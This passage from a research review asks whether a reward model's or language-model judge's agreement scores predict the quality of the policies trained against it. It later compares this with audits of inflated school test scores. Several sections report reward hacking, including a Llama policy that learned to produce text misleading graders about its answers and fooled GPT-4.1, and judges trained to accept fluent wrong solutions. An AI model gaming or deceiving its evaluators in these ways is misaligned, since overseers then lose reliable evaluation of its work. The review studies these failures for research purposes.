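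Accuracy on one kind of prompt also did not always predict results on that kind. For mathematics, the rank correlation was 0.61 under best-of-n but only 0.15 under PPO. PPO trains a single policy on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one category can affect its answers in another. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two improved the predictions only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO.

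### Can a reward model be too accurate?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) went further, reporting that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones.

The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. Training them for different lengths of time gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. The researchers trained the policies with PPO, stopping if a policy moved too far from its starting point, and scored the results with three independent reward models. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

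The independent reward models are the main weakness of this experiment. Their accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than those of the best reward models being tested. A policy could improve in ways they failed to detect, or exploit errors they shared with its own reward model. The comparison also favours moderate accuracy, because many of the reward models were moderately accurate and few were near the top. The single best run could easily come from the middle of the range by chance, even if accuracy helped a little.

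Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, and that the reward models that work best in training give more useful variation in their scores. The second suggestion partly fits Razin and colleagues' finding that low reward variance slows training. The scores of the reward model that worked best varied more than those of the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. Their results are reasonable evidence that the most accurate reward model need not be the best choice, but weak evidence that additional accuracy does harm.

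### A test with human votes

All of these experiments used reward models as the reference. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgments instead and found more support for accuracy as a predictor.

The researchers chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench and used each one to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen answer from the rest of the ranking became the rejected one. They then applied DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a policy directly on such pairs without scoring new answers during training. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes over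 six days in September 2024.

The choice of reward model made a visible difference. The best of the nine policies scored 1216 on the site's scale and the worst 1172, so the best would win about 56% of direct comparisons between the two. Llama scored 1178 before this training, and four of the nine policies scored slightly below that, although these four differences were well within the margin of error.

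Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements that could have predicted the votes. They had a separate set of 16,038 human preferences over answers from 20 models, and a set of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The best single predictor was pairwise accuracy on the human preferences. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 models overall, which averages over many judgements, had almost no correlation with the votes. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the votes.

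The prediction improved further when they focused on each reward model's weak areas. They divided the human preferences into six overlapping categories, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and put the accuracies in each category on a common scale. A reward model's lower scores predicted the votes better than its average or best scores, with a correlation of up to 0.80.

A simple example shows why one weak category might matter so much. Suppose one reward model is 70% accurate in each of four categories, while another is 80% accurate in three and 40% accurate in the fourth. Both average 70%. But in the fourth category, the second reward model gives the worse answer the higher score 60% of the time, so training makes the policy worse there. The policy uses the same parameters in every category, so a fault learned in the fourth, such as padding, can spread to the others. Frick and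 colleagues similarly argue that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

One exception in Frick and colleagues' data is InternLM2-7B-Reward, which ordered only 44% of pairs correctly on a set of programming problems but produced the third-best policy in the human vote. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only nine reward models. The usual 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96, which is too wide to show that the weakest categories predict better than the average. They also compared many measurements, so the one with the highest correlation is likely to look more predictive than it is.

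The training method probably also helped accuracy predict the results. With DPO, the reward models scored only 16 answers per prompt, all from the starting policy. A rare flaw in a reward model would have affected few of the training pairs, and the policy had no chance to exploit it over successive updates. Frick and colleagues warn that methods such as PPO might place different demands on a reward model.

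RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the human votes, although accuracy on another set of pairs predicted them. All nine reward models did well on RewardBench, so their scores had little room to differ, but a negative correlation still suggests that something was wrong with the test.

### What the test pairs make easy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) traced part of this problem to the test answers. They studied mathematics, where they could use the correctness of the final answer as the reference.

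For each of 14 open reward models, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted the best-of-n formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to both the training score and the reference score. Their measure of overoptimization, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the reference curve, so it is zero when the curves coincide. Computing γ requires more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so they looked for a test that would predict it with less computation.

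The table shows six of the 16 designs they tried, with the share of the variation in γ that each test's accuracy explained (r²) for two policies. In tests with several answers, a reward model passes an item only if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one.

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from a GPT-4 base model | 0.03 | 0.01 |
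| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 base model | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one answer in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

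RewardBench uses the design in the first row for mathematics, and accuracy on it explained almost nothing about training results. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and skip many steps, while the GPT-4 base model tends to write at length, so a reward model could tell them apart by length or style without checking the mathematics. When both answers came from language models and looked alike, the reward model had to detect the error, and its accuracy became informative. Using several incorrect answers from different models improved the test further because they contained a wider range of mistakes. The group's earlier benchmark, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, had also tracked optimized policies better than RewardBench did by comparing one correct solution with several wrong ones.

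Since γ comes from best-of-n sampling, it is bound to predict best-of-n results on the same problems. It also explained over 70% of the variation in PPO results, which is a more demanding check. But the benchmark designs that best predicted γ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design explained about 83% of the variation in PPO results, while another, which tracked γ more closely, explained 74%. Kim and colleagues see this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmark design, and advise against tuning a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible. With so few reward models, a gap of this size could also be due to chance.

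Better test pairs can therefore make accuracy much more informative, at least in mathematics. The evidence from other fields is weaker. In a smaller experiment with nine reward models and best-of-16, Kim and colleagues' design also predicted results in programming and safety better than existing benchmarks did. In safety, though, they judged the outcomes with another language model, and r² was not statistically significant.

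### Best-of-n and PPO disagree

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the original benchmark along similar lines. Its 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, cover six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Scores on the two benchmarks also correlated less strongly for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues trained, which may mean that other developers had tuned their models to the original.

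The new benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87. The conditions favoured a high correlation, because the reward models varied widely in quality and the researchers had deliberately picked a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made little difference.

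The researchers then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. They had deliberately spoiled three by reversing labels in the training data. Three others were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is from a different model family than the policy, and two were trained on preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The remaining nine matched the policy in both model family and training prompts. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks used to evaluate PPO. The table shows ten of the 17 reward models.

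| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Matched | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Matched | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Matched | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Spoiled | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Spoiled | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Spoiled | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Different family | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Different family | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
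| Different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score was also the best of the 17 for best-of-n sampling. Under PPO, however, it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, and one of the spoiled reward models raised it more. The other two reward models from the Llama Instruct family did little better, and reducing the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not close the gap. The families are closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both derive from the same base model. These three reward models also had the highest scores on the original RewardBench, so the problem is not specific to RewardBench 2.

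Malik and colleagues do not establish why the model family matters. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from their own base model or closely related models, which might contribute. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own family, instead of using the published reward model directly.

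### Screening and ranking

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is 0.72. When the three spoiled models are excluded, it is −0.72. The positive correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between very bad reward models and the rest, and the negative one mostly from the mismatched reward models, which scored well on the benchmark but poorly in training. For best-of-n, excluding the spoiled models lowers the correlation from 0.92 to 0.66.

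We should expect accuracy and outcome to be less correlated among reward models with similar accuracy, because other influences on the outcome account for more of the variation. Suppose the correlation is 0.87 over a wide range of accuracy, and the relationship has the same slope and the same amount of noise throughout. Among reward models with a third of that spread in accuracy, the correlation would be only about 0.5. Developers usually have to make predictions within a narrow range like this, which is harder, because they are choosing between several good reward models.

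Frick and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy can give a rough ranking of good reward models when the test pairs resemble real use and the optimization is mild. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy gave no such ranking under PPO. A developer could have used their benchmark to reject all three spoiled reward models. But the nine matched reward models scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on the benchmark, and their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model that ranked eighth of the nine.

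## Do language-model judges with similar agreement train similar models?

Language-model judges with similar agreement can train very different models. Liu and colleagues compared judges that had all learned to imitate the same reference judge. Judges with nearly equal agreement scores (alphas) trained policies with very different reference scores, and the most successful policy was deceiving the reference judge as well as the judge that trained it. Judges that reason before scoring often agree more closely with people or with a stronger judge, but that agreement alone doesn't show that they are better training targets.

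### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

The reference, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 models, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to reproduce those scores. The judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges had up to 8 billion and learned in two stages. In the first, called distillation, they learned to reproduce the reference's written reasoning along with its score. In the second, GRPO rewarded them for accurate scores:

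reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

The reward is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for the largest possible error. The second stage, GRPO, mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly. It cut the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% after distillation alone to less than 1%.

The 738 test answers came from the same collection as the training data, which Liu and colleagues had limited to answers by a pool of other models. They used the judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the reference scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table shows alpha multiplied by 100.

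| Judge | Alpha | Reference score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as training went on |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell as training went on |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled from medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average |
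| 8B, reasoning, distilled from short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell as training went on |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Fell as training went on |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell as training went on |

Three of these judges have alphas within 0.1 of each other, but the policies trained against them had three different outcomes. The judge with the highest alpha led to reward hacking. It used rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria that the reference wrote for each prompt. Rubrics raised the alpha of the original 14B model from 42 to 61, but they added only two points after fine-tuning and did not prevent the decline.

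The judges' own scores did not show the decline, because nearly all the policies approached the maximum of 9. Among judges without reasoning, a larger one delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, much as larger reward models did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy against the 14B judge with four different penalties for moving away from the starting policy, and none prevented the reward hacking.

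A rare but serious error barely changes an alpha computed this way. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, so the squared distance between two random scores averages 12.5. If a judge gives a 9 to one answer that deserves a 0, the mean squared disagreement over 738 answers rises by 81/738, or 0.11, and alpha falls by 0.009, which is less than one point on the table's scale. Yet a policy trained against that judge might need only that kind of answer to score well.

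Liu and colleagues also had the reference reason briefly, moderately or at length, and trained an 8B judge on each version. The resulting judges wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per answer. More reasoning raised alpha and led to better reference scores, so higher agreement did accompany better outcomes in this comparison.

### The policy that deceived the reference

Policies trained against the distilled reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, and then their reference scores rose quickly. To find out why, Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers by the Llama policy trained against the 4B judge. The policy had stopped doing what users asked and instead produced text that misled graders about the quality of its answers.

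The researchers had seen policies try to manipulate judges in earlier experiments, so they had already included a warning in the grading instructions. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, Arena-Hard's judge, which had played no part in training. On the benchmark's creative writing portion, where the baseline is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics questions, it scored only 39.1%. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

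Liu and colleagues also trained two judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. The judge without reasoning agreed with the reference on 90.0% of pairs, and the reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%. Training against the judge without reasoning again led to reward hacking. The Llama policy trained against the reasoning judge again deceived GPT-4.1, even more effectively than with a judge that scores single answers, and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

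Both groups of policies learned to exploit their judges. The reference, gpt-oss-120b, gave low scores to the exploits learned against judges without reasoning, but high scores to those learned against the distilled reasoning judges, because it made the same mistake as those judges. Its scores therefore make reasoning judges look like clearly better training targets, and an audit that relied on them would have passed policies that exploit their judges.

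Distillation is a plausible explanation. A judge that learns to reproduce the reference's reasoning may also pick up its blind spots, so outputs that deceive the small judge will probably deceive the reference too. This fits the results for judges trained without distillation, which also reasoned before scoring but produced policies that the reference scored poorly. Liu and colleagues concluded that access to the reference's reasoning was essential, though they did not test whether shared blind spots were the cause. Their results support the claim that a distilled reasoning judge passes on more of what the reference rewards, including what it rewards by mistake, but not the broader claim that reasoning judges are better.

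### Reasoning judges in other experiments

The advantage reversed with a different kind of reference. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing. Its reference was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters that learned to predict, without reasoning, which of two stories Reddit users had voted higher. The model was right for 79% of new pairs. Smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to match its verdicts, some with reasoning and some without.

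The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. Raychev and colleagues then trained policies with online DPO, in which the judge compares new pairs of answers from the current policy at each step. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the judge without reasoning received a higher peak rating from the reference.

Among their 4B judges, the more accurate judge did not always train the better policy. The fine-tuned reasoning judge matched the reference on 83% of test pairs, compared with 60% for the same model before fine-tuning on the reference. Yet by step 460, the policy trained against the fine-tuned judge had fallen from a peak rating of 803 to 501, while the policy trained against the original model was at 542. The policy trained against the judge without reasoning peaked higher than the one trained against the fine-tuned reasoning judge, at 961.

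In both experiments, the judges most like the reference did better. Liu and colleagues' reference reasons before it scores, and the judges that had copied its reasoning produced the highest reference scores. Raychev and colleagues' reference gives only a verdict, and judges that did the same usually won. Resemblance could therefore explain both results, even if reasoning is neither good nor bad in itself. But other differences could too. Raychev and colleagues trained their two kinds of judge by different methods, so they cannot attribute the result to reasoning alone, and a smaller follow-up with another judge as the reference was inconclusive.

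*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined instead whether judges reached correct verdicts for the right reasons. It compared two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. Each judge supervised the training of a copy of Qwen3-8B. Both policies' training scores rose steadily, but only the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions, while the other policy's average on those tests collapsed.

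Lai and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, check the explanations each judge gave for its correct verdicts. In their example, a user describes freezing during a presentation and gets one sympathetic reply and one clinical reply. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points.

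| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

This is good evidence that benchmark accuracy can miss a difference that matters in training, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused it. The comparison involves only two judges, and one of them, Qwen3-14B, comes from the same model family as the policy, which Malik and colleagues found to matter for reward models. A judge's written explanation also may not be what determined its verdict.

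Judges of very different sizes can also train similar policies. In *QUBRIC* (2026), three judges applied the same rubrics to the same prompts and produced policies of comparable quality. One had 32 billion parameters, one had 235 billion, and the third was a proprietary Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic. The paper attributes this to its rubrics, which leave the judge only the narrower job of applying given criteria. Liu and colleagues' 14B judge failed despite having rubrics, but it used them only as guidance for a single overall score. Another Sonnet model evaluated the *QUBRIC* policies, so a weakness common to the graders could have gone unnoticed there too.

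### School mathematics, where an answer key replaces the reference judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own answers to GSM8K problems without seeing the answer key, which served as the reference. Training on those verdicts raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was this low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the model got 84% right before training and had far fewer wrong answers for training to make convincing.

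Judges from other model families also accepted a larger share of wrong answers after training. The share rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B. A panel that required judges from three families to all accept an answer still passed 55% of the wrong ones.

Wang (2026) asked in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* what determines how quickly and thoroughly a policy learns to fool a judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After training on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama and OLMo-2 families. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct, without writing any reasoning. The reward depended on how strongly the judge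 favoured "Yes" over "No".

Wang trained 12 combinations of judge and policy with GRPO, using two to four runs for each. In all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this, the judge accepted more held-out answers after training, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error. With some weak judges, accuracy collapsed. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic slip. In one, every step is right until the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

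Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, which a developer could mistake for learning. The policy samples its answers at random during training, and Wang found in four combinations that these samples had mostly shifted toward the answers to which the policy already gave the highest probability. When the policy gave its most likely answer to each held-out problem, it did hardly any better than before training.

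To test whether the judges' rewards were the problem, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it could learn under this recipe and the problem was the judges' rewards. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of progress under the judges may have had little to do with them. The control used only two runs per policy.

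### How deeply each judge was fooled

Wang measured each judge's initial discrimination by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer from the policy above a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To measure the effect of training, Wang fixed a passing score for each combination at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, and then tracked the false-positive rate:

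fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

If a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later, the fooled fraction is 0.31/0.84, or 0.37. The table shows the seven judges that trained the smaller policy. Its last three columns cover either steps 101–150 or step 150 only.

| Judge | Initial AUC | Wrong answers accepted at first | Wrong answers accepted later | Fooled fraction | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
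|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Llama, 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama, 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |

Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between initial AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, so policies tended to fool the more discriminating judges less. This is partial evidence that agreement is predictive, since AUC measures a form of agreement with the answer key. Higher AUC also helped accuracy. Training against the best judge did not improve the smaller policy's accuracy, but training against the weakest judges severely reduced it.

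The correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the combinations as independent when they share eight judges and two policies. The Llama 8B and Qwen2.5 3B judges differed by only 0.002 in AUC, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge more. Outcomes also varied among judges of similar size, with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 for the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wang limits the finding to judges without special training, because other researchers have found that policies can still exploit more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones.

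Wang then looked for a better predictor of the outcome than AUC. Using eight combinations, a fixed rule selected the slope relating a judge's raw score to the chance that the answer is correct from among eight candidates. The slope's rank correlation with the fooled fraction had a magnitude of 0.95, against 0.76 for AUC. Wang locked this choice and its fitted predictions before training the smaller policy against three new judges. The slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly and had about half the slope's average error. The test was inconclusive, because a random guess orders three judges perfectly one time in six. But it illustrates that a predictor chosen for its fit to eight cases can easily predict new ones poorly.

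### Does a weaker judge fail faster?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model against a language-model judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The policy started slightly below the judge's accuracy of 67% and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner.

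Wang tested whether the time it takes to fool a judge depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy, or only on the judge's own ability. If the gap matters, a judge further ahead of its policy should take longer to fool. The 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B Qwen judge was of the 1.5B policy, by both parameter count and initial skill. Yet the fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 with the 7B judge. A second comparison chosen in advance showed the same pattern.

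The two sets of results are compatible, because both show policies fooling weaker judges sooner. They differ on whether the policy's strength also matters, and Wang's 12 combinations are too few to settle this statistically. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy. That pairing showed no sign that the gap between judge and policy matters, but the judge solved problems about as well as the policy and came from a different family, so the result is weak evidence about judges overseeing clearly stronger models.

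Zhou's results suggest that how a judge uses its ability can matter more than how much ability it has. When the judge was told to rework the problem while checking a proposed answer, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. The same model accepted only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. If a judge passes only answers that match the one it reached independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its error rate, which was about 7% here. This protection works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it has no obvious equivalent for essays or stories.

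### Which answers the agreement score covers

Agreement failed to separate good training targets from bad ones in three studies that measured it on existing datasets. Liu and colleagues used other models' answers, Raychev and colleagues used Reddit stories, and Lai and colleagues used public benchmarks. Wang measured agreement on the policy's own answers and found a moderate relationship with the outcome. The results could differ because an existing dataset may contain few of the wrong answers that the policy already gives and the judge already accepts.

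The comparison between experiments is only suggestive, though. Wang's judges varied widely, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89, while most of Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned judges had alphas between 85 and 90, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Wen and colleagues made a direct comparison and found no clear improvement from testing reward models on the policy's own answers.

Measuring agreement on the policy's own answers would probably not have revealed the deception that Liu and colleagues found either. The sharp rise in reference scores came only after 700 steps or more, so the starting policy probably gave few or no deceptive answers. Agreement can also decline during training. Kenton and colleagues found that the correlation between their judge's verdicts and the answer key fell steadily throughout training, although the judge never changed. In Zhou's experiment, the judge at first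 accepted correct answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but after training the difference was 6 points.

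## What did audit tests show about rising school test scores?

Education researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. When officials judge schools by their pupils' test scores, the scores usually rise, but the pupils may not have learned more. Researchers check this mainly with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that teachers have little reason to prepare for. In the best-known American cases, scores rose much less on the audit test than on the test used to judge schools.

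### Accountability and Campbell's law

Test-based accountability means using pupils' scores to reward, penalize or publicly rank schools, teachers or the pupils themselves. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) describes how it spread in the United States. By the end of the 1970s, at least 29 states had minimum competency tests, which pupils typically had to pass to graduate. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made testing compulsory in all public schools and threatened corrective action against schools that missed their progress targets.

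Ho and Polikoff criticize a common division of labour, in which test developers collect evidence that a score describes what a pupil knows and leave others to justify using the scores to judge schools. The developers' evidence usually comes from conditions in which little depends on the result. It may show that the test is reliable and that pupils who score higher know more mathematics. But it doesn't show that a school whose average has risen by ten points has taught more mathematics, because teachers under pressure may raise scores in ways that nobody used when the developers collected their evidence. High reliability doesn't rule this out, because a class that has drilled one question format will get high scores consistently.

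The psychologist Donald Campbell stated the general problem in 1979. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The law resembles Goodhart's, but it covers harm to the activity itself as well as to the accuracy of the measure. In a school, that means worse teaching as well as misleading scores.

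### The design of an audit

An audit compares the change in scores on the high-stakes test with the change on a lower-stakes test of the same subject. The two tests rarely share a scale, so researchers divide each change in the average score by the standard deviation of pupils' scores. If scores rise by 0.40 standard deviations on the high-stakes test and by 0.10 on the lower-stakes test, 0.30 standard deviations of the gain did not carry over. Researchers interpret such a gap as score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the improvement in what the scores are meant to measure.

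The usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils across the country. A state's result for one grade and subject typically comes from about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than one pupil could finish. NAEP publishes no results for individual schools, and teachers seldom prepare pupils for it.

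Comparing changes in scores instead of levels removes the effect of some differences between the tests. If pupils always make less effort on NAEP because the results have no consequences for them, their scores will be lower every year, but this will not affect the change from year to year. Effort distorts the comparison only if the difference in effort between the tests changes over time.

### A district that had switched tests

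Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) ran an unusually direct audit of third-graders' scores in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. The pupils were in a large, high-poverty urban district that published its schools' results. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C, until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools, where teachers had had no reason to prepare pupils for it since the 1986 switch.

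The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national average for the seventh month of third grade. When the district switched to Test B, the median school's mathematics score fell from 4.25 to 3.7, partly because Test B's norms came from a more recent national sample and were harder to meet. By 1990 the published score was back up to 4.3, so pupils appeared to have gained more than half a school year. The table shows how they scored on the old test, using its 1986 norms.

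| Subject | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The median mathematics score on Test C was 3.7 when calculated with norms as recent as Test B's. By the end of third grade, Test B was therefore overstating mathematics achievement by about six months, or roughly half a school year. The 1986 score on Test C was probably inflated too, because teachers were preparing pupils for that test at the time, so the fall since then doesn't necessarily mean that pupils had learned less.

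The gap also varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, including one that scored more than three years lower, while another five scored slightly higher on Test C. A parent comparing schools by their published results could not have told which scores to discount.

Another group of pupils took a test the researchers wrote to cover the same content as Test B, partly with open-ended questions. Because such questions may be harder, the researchers first calibrated the new test in two other districts that did not use Test B as their high-stakes test. Pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on it than on Test B in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading.

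The evidence for reading is mixed. Scores on Test C had fallen since 1986, as in mathematics, but the median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B in 1990. Reading scores on Test B had also risen by only one month since 1987, so there was hardly any gain that could have been inflated.

### Kentucky, Texas and New York

Later audits covered whole states. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a new state test and based rewards and sanctions for schools on the results. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron reported in 1998 that gains in mathematics on this test were about four times as large as the state's gains on NAEP. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, a 1996 RAND survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues, found that teachers credited their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved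 knowledge or skills.

Texas attracted more attention because the gains on its state test, the TAAS, were so large that people called them a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the TAAS to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared four-year gains on the TAAS with those on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998, white pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations on the TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the TAAS, while pupils of colour as a single group gained 0.15 on NAEP. Across grades, subjects and groups, the TAAS gains were about two to six times as large as the NAEP gains.

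The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between white and black pupils. The gap narrowed substantially on the TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP. If schools with many poor or minority pupils were under the most pressure and did the most test preparation, their TAAS scores would have been the most inflated. Klein and colleagues considered this plausible but had no direct evidence for it.

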